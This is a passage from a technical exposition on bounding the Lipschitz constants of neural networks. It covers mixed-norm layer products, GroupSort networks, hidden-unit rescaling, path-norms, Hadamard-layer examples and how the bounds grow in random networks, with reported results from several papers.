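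The six tractable norms are those whose exponent stays the same or rises from input to output. With only these norms, a chain that reaches ℓ2 cannot return to ℓ1, and one that reaches ℓ∞ must stay there. For ℓ∞ inputs, the only such chain is the ordinary row-sum product. For ℓ2 inputs, the chain can use spectral norms for some number of layers, switch to ℓ∞ with one 2→∞ norm, and continue with row sums. A ten-layer network with a single output has only ten such chains.

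Improving on row sums for ℓ∞ inputs therefore requires one of the hard-to-compute norms, or a bound on it. Accepting a factor of $\sqrt n$ at the first layer and using spectral norms afterwards gives the same bound as converting an ℓ2 bound to ℓ∞ at the input. If the table includes the easily computed spectral bounds, the shortest path is at least as good as both that conversion and the row-sum product, and it can be better than both by switching norms at a later layer.

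For a classifier, all pairs of classes share the values of $B$ up to the last hidden layer. For each of the three choices of $p$, the constant for classes $c$ and $j$ is at most $B_{m-1}(p)$ times the dual norm of $w_c-w_j$, so the smallest of the three products can be used as the bound. Each pair needs only three extra row norms, and different pairs can use different hidden norms.

### Networks built for a mixed chain

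One can also choose the norms before training, rather than fitting them to given weights, and constrain the weights during training so that the product is at most 1. However, such a constraint may exclude useful functions. Huster and colleagues proved that, with ReLU and row-sum norms, it excludes even $|x|$.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, avoid this restriction by replacing ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the hidden units' values within groups. Wherever the order within the groups stays the same, GroupSort only rearranges coordinates, so it preserves the ℓp length of a small change for every $p$. It is therefore 1-Lipschitz in every ℓp norm, and the product bound holds with the same mixed chain as before. For example, a network can compute $|x|$ by outputting $x$ and $-x$ from the first layer, sorting them into $-|x|$ and $|x|$, and selecting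 the larger with the second layer. Both weight matrices have row-sum norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant of $|x|$.

Their approximation theorem covers networks in which the first weight matrix has a p→∞ norm of 1, every later matrix has a row-sum norm of 1, and GroupSort uses groups of two. On any closed and bounded set of inputs, these networks can approximate every real-valued function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓp, to any accuracy. The first layer converts from the ℓp norm to ℓ∞, so the constraints on the later layers are the same for every $p$.

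The proof relies on a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which gives conditions under which a family of functions can approximate all others of some kind. Here the family must meet two conditions:

- For any two inputs and any two target values that differ by no more than the distance between the inputs, some network takes those values. A single affine layer is enough.
- The larger and the smaller of any two networks' outputs must also be the output of a network in the family. To construct it, run the two networks side by side, sort their outputs, and select one.

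The proof requires ℓ∞ in the hidden layers because it combines networks side by side. Combining two networks this way stacks the rows of their first matrices and places their later matrices in separate blocks. The p→∞ norm and the row-sum norm are both maxima over rows, so they remain 1, but the spectral norm can increase. For example, stacking two identity matrices gives a spectral norm of about 1.41. Anil and colleagues therefore could not extend the proof to networks with spectral constraints in every layer, and they left open whether the result holds for such networks. They did find that spectral constraints often made networks easier to train. Their main experiments constrained either the spectral norm in every layer or the row sums in every layer, so they do not test a mixed chain such as 2→∞ followed by row sums.

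*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau, 2021) studies this 2→∞ case and proves that such a network can represent exactly any piecewise linear function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2. Any such function can be written using only maxima and minima of its linear pieces. The rows of the first matrix are then the gradients of the pieces, each with an ℓ2 length of at most 1, as the 2→∞ norm constraint requires. The later layers compute the maxima and minima by sorting and selecting. If the function has $m$ pieces on convex regions, a network with $2\lceil\log_2m\rceil+1$ layers and at most $3m^2+m-1$ hidden units is enough. For eight pieces, that is 7 layers and at most 199 units.

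A layer product can therefore be tight even for a complicated function. Every piecewise linear function with an ℓ2 constant of 1 can be computed by some GroupSort network whose mixed product is also 1. But the construction starts from a list of the function's linear pieces, which for a trained network is usually far too long to write down, so it is impractical for tightening an existing network's bound.

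Tanielian and colleagues prove that on the order of $(2\sqrt d/\varepsilon)^{d^2}$ hidden units are enough to approximate a general 1-Lipschitz function within $\varepsilon$ on the unit cube in $d\ge2$ dimensions. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, this expression is 640,000 in two dimensions and about $7\times10^{13}$ in three. These are upper bounds from one construction, so smaller networks may be enough.

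The symbol $\|W\|_{2,\infty}$ means different things in different papers, which can cause errors when combining their results. Tanielian and colleagues use it for the 2→∞ operator norm, which is the largest ℓ2 length of a row. Bartlett and colleagues use it for the largest ℓ2 length of a column, which is the 1→2 operator norm. For the matrix with rows $(1,-2,3)$ and $(0,1,-1)$, the 2→∞ norm is 3.74 and the 1→2 norm is 3.16.

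*Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (Han, Ji and Xv, 2026) uses the 2→∞ chain to prove that a solver for partial differential equations converges. The solver works backwards in time and trains new networks at each step, with targets computed from the networks for later times. If the networks' Lipschitz constants could grow at every step, the approximation error might grow too. Constrained GroupSort networks can approximate the target with a Lipschitz constant fixed in advance. The chain ends in ℓ∞, so it bounds each output separately. If each of $r$ outputs has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of $K$, the whole output vector has an ℓ2 constant of at most $\sqrt r\,K$.

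Han and colleagues state that their result does not prove that the required network size is independent of dimension. Their proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the expected loss, and each of their three neural-network benchmarks violates at least one assumption of the convergence analysis. The mixed chain has a clear role in the theory, but these benchmarks do not show how well networks train under it.

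## Rescaling hidden units and multiplying absolute values

Many different sets of weights make a ReLU network compute the same function. For any $c>0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cs)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ multiplies its output by $c$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ cancels the change. *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) calls this operation rescaling. Rescaling leaves the function and its Lipschitz constant unchanged, but it can change the product bound.

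For example, multiplying the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 3 turns the example network into

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad w_2=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac13&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product with the original weights | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1.41 × 1.41 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Product after rescaling | 6 × 1.33 = 8 | 4.24 × 1.05 = 4.47 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| True constant | 2 | 2 | 2 |

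With a factor of $c\ge1$ instead of 3, the ℓ∞ product is $2c+2$, which grows without limit as $c$ increases. Rescaling changes the product only if units in the same layer get different factors, because a factor shared by the whole layer multiplies one layer's norm and divides the next one's by the same amount.

Ordinary training does not remove these differences. Neyshabur and colleagues show that a single step of gradient descent can make two rescaled versions of the same network compute different functions. A trained network's product bound therefore depends partly on how its hidden units are scaled.

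### The best scaling in ℓ∞

Let $|W|$ be the matrix $W$ with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Start from a vector of ones, with one entry per input, and compute

$$u_0=\mathbf 1,\qquad u_i=|W_i|\,u_{i-1}.$$

Each entry of $u_i$ bounds the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of the corresponding hidden unit. If every input changes by at most $t$, unit $j$ of the first layer changes by at most $t$ times its absolute row sum, which is $t\,(u_1)_j$. ReLU cannot enlarge this change, so the same argument applies to the next layer, with $u_1$ in place of the all-ones vector.

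Now divide each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by its entry, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. If $D_i$ is the diagonal matrix with $u_i$ on its diagonal, and $D_0$ and $D_m$ are identity matrices, the new weights are $D_i^{-1}W_iD_{i-1}$. Row $j$ of a hidden layer then has absolute sum

$$\frac{1}{(u_i)_j}\sum_k|(W_i)_{jk}|\,(u_{i-1})_k=1.$$

Every hidden layer now has row-sum norm 1, so the product equals the norm of the output layer. This is the largest entry of $u_m=|W_m|\cdots|W_1|\mathbf 1$, which is also the largest row sum of $|W_m|\cdots|W_1|$:

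$$\prod_{i=1}^m\|D_i^{-1}W_iD_{i-1}\|_\infty=\big\|\,|W_m|\cdots|W_1|\,\big\|_\infty.$$

The right-hand side is the absolute-value product. Pintore and Després derive it from the gradient formula, without rescaling, and prove that for the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms it lies between the formal constant and the ordinary product.

No other rescaling gives a smaller ℓ∞ product. Let the $D_i$ for the hidden layers be any diagonal matrices with positive entries. Row sums ignore signs, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so

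$$\prod_{i=1}^m\|D_i^{-1}W_iD_{i-1}\|_\infty=\prod_{i=1}^m\big\|D_i^{-1}|W_i|D_{i-1}\big\|_\infty\ge\big\|\,|W_m|\cdots|W_1|\,\big\|_\infty.$$

The diagonal matrices disappear on the right because each one meets its own inverse.

For the rescaled example network, $u_1=(6,2)$ and the output entry is $6/3+2=4$. The original weights give $u_1=(2,2)$ and the same output entry, $2+2=4$. The method therefore undoes the increase from 4 to 8 but cannot reach the true constant of 2.

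If a unit's entry is zero, every path from the inputs to that unit contains a zero weight, so its output is constant. We can delete the unit and add its constant contribution to the next layer's biases.

The calculation needs one matrix-vector product per layer, which for a dense layer is roughly as much work as adding up its rows. For convolutions with stride 1 and circular padding, all pixels in a channel keep the same entry, so one number per channel is enough. The entry for output channel $a$ is $\sum_b\|F_{ab}\|_1u_b$, where $u_b$ is the entry for input channel $b$. With zero padding, this formula still gives an upper bound.

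For a classifier, the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of the score difference between classes $c$ and $j$ is at most $|w_c-w_j|\,u_{m-1}$, so each pair of classes again adds only the product of one row with $u_{m-1}$.

### The ℓ1 version

The ℓ1 norm of a matrix is a column sum, so the calculation runs backwards from the output:

$$v_m=\mathbf 1,\qquad v_{i-1}=|W_i|^\top v_i.$$

A hidden unit's entry in $v_i$ bounds the total change in the outputs divided by the change in that unit. Multiplying each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by its entry, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same entry, makes every column sum 1 in the layers after the first. The largest column sum of the first layer is then $\big\|\,|W_m|\cdots|W_1|\,\big\|_1$. The proof that no rescaling gives a smaller bound is the same as for ℓ∞, with column sums in place of row sums.

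For the rescaled example network, $v_1=(\tfrac13,1)$. Applying these factors restores the original weights and lowers the ℓ1 product from 4 to 2, making the bound exact.

The best scalings for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 usually differ, because the ℓ∞ scaling depends on the weights between the inputs and a hidden unit, while the ℓ1 scaling depends on the weights between that unit and the outputs. This doesn't matter in practice, because we can compute the bound from the vectors $u_i$ or $v_i$ without changing the stored network.

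### Weighted norms and other activations

We can get the same bound by keeping the weights and changing how we measure the hidden layers. In hidden layer $i$, define the length of a change $h$ as

$$\|h\|=\max_j\frac{|h_j|}{(u_i)_j}.$$

This is the ℓ∞ norm with a separate scale for each hidden unit. If we measure a layer's input with $u_{i-1}$ and its output with $u_i$, the layer's operator norm is the row sum above, which is 1. Chaining the layers gives the absolute-value product again. For ℓ1, the corresponding norm is $\sum_j(v_i)_j|h_j|$.

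The weighted norm also works for activations that do not permit rescaling. For example, $\tanh(3s)$ is not $3\tanh(s)$, so changing a tanh unit's outgoing weights cannot undo the effect of multiplying its incoming weights by 3. The weighted-norm argument requires only that $|\sigma(s)-\sigma(t)|\le|s-t|$. Applying $\sigma$ then does not increase the size of any coordinate of the difference between two hidden vectors, so it does not increase the weighted norm of that difference. For GELU, each activation layer again multiplies the bound by about 1.13.

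In ℓ∞, the output of max-pooling over a window changes by at most the largest change within the window, so the entry for that output is the largest entry of $u$ in the window. For a residual block $x+g(x)$, the new vector is the sum of the vector entering the block and the vector calculated for $g$.

### Why ℓ2 is different

Both halves of the argument rely on norms that depend only on the absolute values of the matrix entries. The spectral norm also depends on their signs. For the earlier matrix with rows $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, taking absolute values raises it from $\sqrt2$ to 2. In ℓ2, the absolute-value product is still a valid bound, but it can be larger than the product of spectral norms. For the example network, it is the length of $(2,2)$, or about 2.83, while the spectral product with the original weights is 2.

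Rescaling can still improve the ℓ2 product, but there is no simple formula for the best scaling. Finding it takes a semidefinite program with one variable per hidden unit. Let $P_i$ be a diagonal matrix containing the squares of the factors that multiply the incoming weights in hidden layer $i$, and let $P_m$ be the identity. Then minimise $\rho$ subject to

$$W_1^\top P_1W_1\preceq\rho I,\qquad W_i^\top P_iW_i\preceq P_{i-1}\quad(i=2,\dots,m),$$

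where $A\preceq B$ means that $B-A$ has no negative eigenvalues. The constraints for $i\ge2$ require every layer after the first to have spectral norm at most 1 after rescaling. This excludes no useful scaling, because multiplying whole layers by constants can move their norms into the first layer. The smallest possible product is $\sqrt\rho$.

LipSDP, the semidefinite method, never gives a larger bound than this program, because it also uses the fact that ReLU's slope is never negative. Its matrix constraint covers the whole network, whereas the program above has a smaller constraint for each layer. Exactly optimising the ℓ2 scaling makes sense only if LipSDP takes too much computation.

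A cheaper approach is to divide each hidden unit's incoming weights by their ℓ2 length. This reduces the rescaled example network's product from 4.47 to 2, but it isn't always the best choice. Consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

Every incoming row already has length 1, and the product is $\sqrt2\times\sqrt3\approx2.45$. Multiplying the third unit's incoming weight by $\sqrt2$ and dividing its outgoing weight by $\sqrt2$ reduces the product to $\sqrt2\times\sqrt{2.5}\approx2.24$, which is the true Lipschitz constant. Any positive scaling gives a valid bound, so a numerical search for a better scaling can stop at any time.

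### Path-norms

Each entry of the absolute-value product $|W_m|\cdots|W_1|$ is a sum over all paths from one input to one output. A path follows one connection per layer and contributes the absolute value of the product of its weights. With a single output, the ℓ∞ absolute-value product is therefore the sum of these contributions over all paths in the network. This sum is the ℓ1 path-norm, where ℓ1 refers to the sum over paths and not to the input norm.

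Rescaling cannot change it. A path through a hidden unit uses one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the factors $c$ and $1/c$ cancel.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) introduced a path-based measure in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, which studies how limits on the size of the weights affect the amount of data a network needs to learn. *Path-SGD* restates their result on rescaling. For a network with a single output, the path-norm is the smallest value that rescaling can give to the following quantity: the largest sum of the absolute values of the incoming weights at any unit, raised to the power of the number of layers. The original example network already attains this minimum, because the sum is 2 at every unit and there are two layers, so the quantity is $2^2=4$, which equals the path-norm.

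A network with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and one output has about 805 million paths. Computing the vectors $u_i$ sums the path weights in a single pass through the network, without listing the paths.

*A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extends path-norms to networks with several outputs, biases, pooling and skip connections. It also gives an example where the path-norm is zero but the layer product grows as $M^2$. One such network has a hidden unit with incoming weight $M$ and outgoing weight 0, and another with incoming weight 0 and outgoing weight $M$. Every path has weight zero, so the function is constant, but both layers have row-sum norm $M$.

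Gonon and colleagues found a path-norm of $1.3\times10^{30}$ for ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. For ResNets with 34 or more layers, the calculation overflowed 32-bit arithmetic. Pruning ResNet18 in 19 rounds, which set many of its weights to zero, reduced the path-norm to about $10^{17}$. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) reports that the calculation takes 15 milliseconds for ResNet18 on a data-centre graphics processor.

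These path-norms were calculated to bound errors on new data. An ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound for one class score would be smaller, because the path-norms add up all 1,000 outputs, include paths that start at biases, and treat max-pooling as a sum. Correcting for the outputs would reduce the total by at most a factor of 1,000, and correcting for pooling by at most a factor of 9, the number of values in each window. It is unclear how much the bias paths contribute, but they would have to make up almost the entire total for removing them to make the bound useful.

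### Pintore and Després's tests

The gain from the absolute-value product depends on how unevenly the network scales its hidden units. Pintore and Després compared it with the ordinary product on random networks, on networks built to approximate known functions, and on trained image classifiers.

The random networks had 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 units, and 3 outputs, with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. They were small enough to compute the formal constant by trying every on/off pattern. Over 1,000 networks, the ℓ∞ absolute-value product averaged 55% of the ordinary product, ranging from 29% to 80%. The formal constant averaged 14% of the ordinary product, so the absolute-value product removed about half of the ordinary product's excess over the formal constant. A more elaborate bound, which averages over ways of grouping consecutive layers, averaged 29% of the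 ordinary product.

The gain was much larger for networks approximating $x^2$ on $[0, 1]$. These networks repeatedly apply a triangular function $g$, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, to produce increasingly fine zigzags. They divide the first zigzag by 4, the second by 16, and so on, then subtract them all from $x$. One extra unit per layer carries the running total forward. Their true Lipschitz constant is known exactly, and the results below are for ℓ∞.

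| Hidden layers | True constant | Absolute-value product | Ordinary product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 5 | 129 |
| 6 | 1.98 | 7 | 2,049 |

The ordinary product grows by a factor of about 4 per layer because it combines the largest weights at each step, even when they belong to different units. The zigzag units have the largest row sums in the hidden layers, but they reach the output only through weights of 1/4, 1/16 and so on. The largest outgoing weight, 1, belongs to the unit carrying the running total. The absolute-value product multiplies each zigzag by its own small weight, so each one adds exactly 1 to the bound.

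This success depends on how the network represents $g$. The results above use $g(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x)$, whose absolute path weights add up to 4, matching the division by 4 at each step. Pintore and Després also tried $g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-2)$, for which the absolute path weights add up to 6. The $r$-th zigzag then adds $(6/4)^r$ to the bound, so the absolute-value product also grows exponentially. The two networks compute the same function on the interval, but no rescaling turns one into the other. On networks approximating the product $xy$ of two inputs, every bound grew exponentially with depth.

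The image classifiers, trained on MNIST, each had two convolutional, two pooling and two dense layers. Model A used average pooling followed by max-pooling, model B used max-pooling twice, and model C was model B with twice as many filters and hidden units. Without regularisation, all three classified 97–98% of test images correctly.

| Model and norm | Ordinary product | Absolute-value product | Reduction |
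|---|---|---|---|
| A, ℓ∞ | 76,020 | 33,640 | 2.3 times |
| B, ℓ∞ | 392,500 | 128,600 | 3.1 times |
| C, ℓ∞ | 638,800 | 160,200 | 4.0 times |
| A, ℓ1 | 2,172 | 802 | 2.7 times |
| B, ℓ1 | 8,916 | 3,190 | 2.8 times |
| C, ℓ1 | 13,480 | 3,790 | 3.6 times |

Across these models and two levels of ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, the bound fell by a factor of 1.9 to 4.4. Regularisation had a larger effect. The stronger setting reduced model A's ordinary ℓ∞ product from 76,020 to 3,678, but test accuracy across the three models fell to between 95% and 97%. The true Lipschitz constants of these classifiers are unknown, so we can't tell from these tests how close the improved bounds are to them.

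How max-pooling was handled mattered even more. Pintore and Després write the maximum as half of a fixed sum plus half of a term that depends on the input, and they tested two ways of doing this. For model C in ℓ1, the first gave an ordinary product of $8.63\times10^9$ and the second gave 13,480 for the same weights. The table uses the second method, which is still looser than necessary in ℓ∞. It gives each max-pooling layer with 2 × 2 windows a factor of 4, although the layer's true ℓ∞ constant is 1. Carrying forward the largest entry in each window, as described above, avoids this factor.

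### Cancellation between paths

Replacing weights with their absolute values removes any cancellation between paths of opposite sign. In the example network, the two paths from the first input cancel when both units are on, so the gradient is $(0,2)$. The absolute-value product adds these paths, giving $(2,2)$ and an ℓ∞ bound of 4.

No bound that uses only the absolute values of the weights can be lower than the absolute-value product. Replacing each weight in the example network with its absolute value gives $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, whose ℓ∞ constant is 4. When the same replacement is made in any ReLU network, sufficiently large positive inputs turn on every unit connected to the input by a path of nonzero weights, so the absolute-value product is the new network's true constant.

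A smaller bound for the original network therefore has to use the signs of the weights. The mixed chain with ℓ1 at the hidden layer uses them through the ∞→1 norm of $W_1$, which is how it reached 2 earlier. The rescaling affects this chain too, raising its value from 2 to 6. Measuring the hidden layer in the weighted ℓ1 norm with $v_1=(\tfrac13,1)$ brings it back to 2.

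## Why the product bound is looser in some norms than in others

An operator norm is exact for a single layer, because the layer stretches some input change by that full amount. The bound can become loose only when we multiply the norms of several layers. The product is exact only if a change that the first layer stretches most comes out as a change that the second layer stretches most, and so on to the output, with the necessary hidden units active throughout. This condition can fail in some ways that loosen the bound equally in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but cancellation between weights of opposite sign mainly loosens it in ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

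### Excess that appears in every norm

Suppose the first layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 1, and the second layer multiplies the two hidden units by 1 and 10. Each input is multiplied by 10 in total, so the true constant is 10 in all three norms. The product bound is $10\times10=100$ in all three, because it multiplies the largest factors of the two layers even though they apply to different units. Here, rescaling the hidden units as in the previous section lowers the bound to the true constant.

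Inactive units cause a different kind of excess. Consider a zigzag function of one number, built from 100 hidden units:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)-\cdots-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-99).$$

The network's slope is 0 for negative $x$ and then alternates between 1 and −1, so the true constant is 1. The product bound is 199 in ℓ∞, 199.2 in ℓ2 and 200 in ℓ1. The formal constant allows every on/off pattern, including the one in which only the 50 units with negative output weights are on, so it is 100. No input produces that pattern, because the last unit is on only when all the others are.

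The rest of the gap, between 100 and about 200, comes from ignoring that ReLU's slope is never negative, as in the absolute-value network. With one hidden layer and ℓ∞ inputs, allowing negative slopes at most doubles the formal constant, as shown earlier. Applying the same argument layer by layer gives a factor of at most 2 per hidden layer, whatever the norm or width.

### Hadamard layers

A Hadamard matrix has entries $+1$ and $-1$, and its rows are perpendicular to one another. Dividing an $n\times n$ Hadamard matrix by $\sqrt n$ gives rows of ℓ2 length 1. For $n=4$, one example is

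$$Q=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

An $n \times n$ orthogonal matrix whose entries all have absolute value $1/\sqrt n$ preserves the ℓ2 length of every vector, so its spectral norm is 1. Each row and column has $n$ entries, so its row-sum and column-sum norms are both $\sqrt n$. For a matrix with $n$ columns, $\sqrt n$ is the largest possible ratio of row-sum norm to spectral norm.

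Symmetric examples exist for every $n$ that is a power of 2, including the one above. For these, $QQ=I$, so applying the layer twice returns the original input. The ℓ2 product is 1, which is exact, but the ℓ∞ product is $\sqrt n\times\sqrt n=n$.

$Q$ maps the ℓ2 ball onto itself, so describing the result as a ball loses nothing. It maps the ℓ∞ ball, which is a cube, to a tilted cube with corners on the coordinate axes at distance $\sqrt n$ from the origin. The row-sum product replaces this tilted cube with the smallest upright cube that contains it, which is $\sqrt n$ times as wide. The second layer stretches the corners of the upright cube most, but the first layer never maps a permitted change to those corners.

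Now put a ReLU layer between the two matrices. Since $Q$ is invertible, some input produces each on/off pattern, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of $QDQ$ over diagonal matrices $D$ of zeros and ones. In ℓ2 this is still 1. For ℓ∞, write $D=\tfrac12(I+Z)$, where $Z$ has $+1$ for units that are on and $-1$ for units that are off. Then

$$QDQ=\tfrac12\,(I+QZQ).$$

The matrix $QZQ$ preserves ℓ2 length, so each row has ℓ2 length 1 and an absolute sum of at most $\sqrt n$. The true ℓ∞ constant is therefore at most $(1+\sqrt n)/2$. For $n=4$ this limit is 1.5, while the product bound is 4. The network reaches the limit when only the last hidden unit is off, because each row of $QDQ$ then has one entry of 3/4 and three of size 1/4. For $n=1{,}024$, the true constant is at most 16.5, while the product bound is 1,024.

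Rescaling the hidden units does not reduce the product bound. Replacing the entries of $Q$ with their absolute values and multiplying the resulting matrix by itself gives a matrix of ones, whose row sums are also $n$. In a network of $m$ such layers with ReLU between them, the ℓ∞ product is $n^{m/2}$. The true ℓ∞ constant is at most $\sqrt n$, because the ℓ2 constant is at most 1 and measuring input changes in ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2 multiplies it by at most $\sqrt n$. The product is therefore too large by a factor of at least $n^{(m-1)/2}$.

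### A layer that favours ℓ∞

The ℓ2 product can be loose even when the ℓ∞ product is exact. Let $A$ be an $n\times n$ matrix with ones in the first column and zeros elsewhere, so that every unit copies the first unit of the previous layer. Its row-sum norm is 1 and its spectral norm is $\sqrt n$. In a ReLU network with $m$ such layers and no biases, every output equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$. The ℓ∞ constant and the ℓ∞ product are therefore both 1. The true ℓ2 constant is $\sqrt n$, because all $n$ outputs change by the same amount, but the ℓ2 product is $n^{m/2}$.

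In the copying network, all but one of the units in each hidden layer have no effect on the output. We can therefore shrink their incoming weights towards zero without changing the function, and the ℓ2 product then approaches the true constant. But the Hadamard network has no idle units, and no rescaling removes its excess in ℓ∞.

### Nonnegative weights

If no weight is negative, no terms cancel, and the absolute-value product is the true ℓ∞ constant, as the previous section showed. This constant equals the row-sum norm of the matrix product $W_m\cdots W_1$, which is the gradient when every unit is on.

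The norm of the full product is also the true constant in ℓ1 and ℓ2, because switching a unit off only reduces entries of the gradient, and reducing the entries of a nonnegative matrix cannot increase any of the three norms. *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2019) proves that, for a wider class of activations, the norm of the full product is a valid Lipschitz constant when the weights are nonnegative.

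The ordinary product of layer norms can still be too large even when no weights are negative. For the network that multiplies its two units by 10 and 1 and then by 1 and 10, the product is ten times the true Lipschitz constant. Exactness also requires the guarantee to cover all inputs, because inputs limited to a small region may never switch on all the units together.

### Small random networks

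Random weights provide a less contrived test. Combettes and Pesquet devised one on 1,000 small networks, measuring everything in ℓ2, and Pintore and Després later repeated it in ℓ∞, as described in the previous section. The table gives averages as a share of the ordinary product in the same norm.

| Quantity | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Formal constant | 45% | 14% |
| Average over groupings of layers | 67% | 45% |

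The ℓ∞ product is looser than the ℓ2 product, even in networks this small. Among the 1,000 ℓ∞ networks, the formal constant never exceeded 28% of the product, while in ℓ2 it averaged 45%. Both products can be even looser than these figures suggest, because the true constant can be lower than the formal one.

The second row of the table is a bound that Combettes and Pesquet derived by writing each on/off matrix as $\tfrac12(I+Z)$, as above, and expanding. For three weight matrices it is

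$$\tfrac14\Big(\|W_3W_2W_1\|+\|W_3W_2\|\,\|W_1\|+\|W_3\|\,\|W_2W_1\|+\|W_3\|\,\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\Big).$$

Multiplying neighbouring matrices before taking the norm accounts for misalignment and cancellation between them. In the ℓ2 test, the norm of $W_3W_2W_1$ averaged 37% of the product of the three separate norms. Misaligned layers would therefore make the ℓ2 product bound loose even in a network with no activations.

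With $L$ hidden layers, the averaged bound is an average of $2^L$ terms, one of which is the ordinary product, so it can't fall below $2^{-L}$ times that product. It can therefore improve on the product by at most a factor of 2 per hidden layer, which is far less than the excess that row sums can accumulate in a wide network.

### How the product grows with width and depth

Let a network have $d$ inputs, $L$ hidden layers of $N$ units and one output, and suppose that no weight exceeds $\theta$ in absolute value. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, bound the spectral product in terms of the largest weight, which here gives

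$$\prod_i\|W_i\|_2\le\theta^{L+1}\sqrt d\,N^L.$$

If every weight has absolute value at most $\theta$, a weight matrix with $k$ rows and $n$ columns has Frobenius norm at most $\theta\sqrt{kn}$. Its spectral norm is no larger than its Frobenius norm, so multiplying these bounds across layers gives a Lipschitz bound that is exponential in depth and polynomial in width.

If every weight equals $\theta$, each gradient entry reaches $\theta^{L+1}N^L$ when all units are on, and the product bound is exact in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. If the weights instead have random signs and the same magnitude, the spectral norm of each layer between hidden units falls from $N\theta$ to about $2\sqrt N\,\theta$. With 10,000 units, this is a fall from $10{,}000\,\theta$ to $200\,\theta$. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms of these layers stay at $N\theta$ because they are the largest column and row sums of the weights' absolute values,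 which don't depend on sign.

Networks usually start training from random weights. A common choice, called He initialisation, draws each weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. For a layer between two hidden layers of width $N$, the variance is $2/N$. An $N\times N$ Gaussian matrix with standard deviation $s$ has spectral norm close to $2s\sqrt N$, so here

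$$\|W\|_2\approx2\sqrt{2/N}\,\sqrt N=2\sqrt2\approx2.83.$$

The absolute value of a Gaussian weight averages about $0.80\,s$, so a typical row or column sum is

$$N\times0.80\sqrt{2/N}\approx1.13\sqrt N.$$

The largest row sum is only slightly higher when $N$ is large. Each extra hidden layer therefore multiplies the ℓ2 product by about 2.83 at any width, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ products by about $1.13\sqrt N$, which is about 113 for $N=10{,}000$.

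In ℓ2, the product bound allows a change to grow by a factor of 2.83 at each layer, but a typical change keeps about the same length. A factor of 2 of this excess comes from misalignment, because the matrix stretches a change that does not depend on the layer's weights by only about $\sqrt2$, half of the maximum. The remaining factor of $\sqrt2$ comes from inactive units, because ReLU blocks the change in about half of the units, which divides its length by about $\sqrt2$.

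In ℓ∞, a layer amplifies a change in its input by the full factor of $1.13\sqrt N$ only if the signs of the change match those of the weights in one row. The previous layer's weights are independent of that row, so about half the signs disagree and most of the row's weighted sum cancels.

Even a factor of 2.83 per layer makes the product very large in a deep network. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) reports an ℓ2 product of about $10^{27}$ for an untrained ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier. That is equivalent to a factor of about 3.5 per layer. The Gaussian calculation does not describe ResNet50 exactly, because ResNet50 has convolutions and skip connections, but the growth per layer is similar.

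### How the true constant grows

The true constant of a random network grows far more slowly. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study networks with no biases. Every layer before the output has Gaussian weights of variance $2/N$, including the first, and the output weights have variance 1. They prove that, with high probability,

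$$L_p(f)\ \text{is of order}\ \begin{cases}\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}&\text{for }1\le p<2,\\[2pt] d^{\,1-1/p}\sqrt{\ln(eL)}&\text{for }p\ge2,\end{cases}$$

where $L_p(f)$ is the constant for ℓp input changes and $\ln(eL)=1+\ln L$. For ℓ∞ inputs, the exponent of $d$ is 1. "Of order" means that the constant lies between $c$ and $C$ times the expression, for fixed positive numbers $c$ and $C$ that the paper does not specify.

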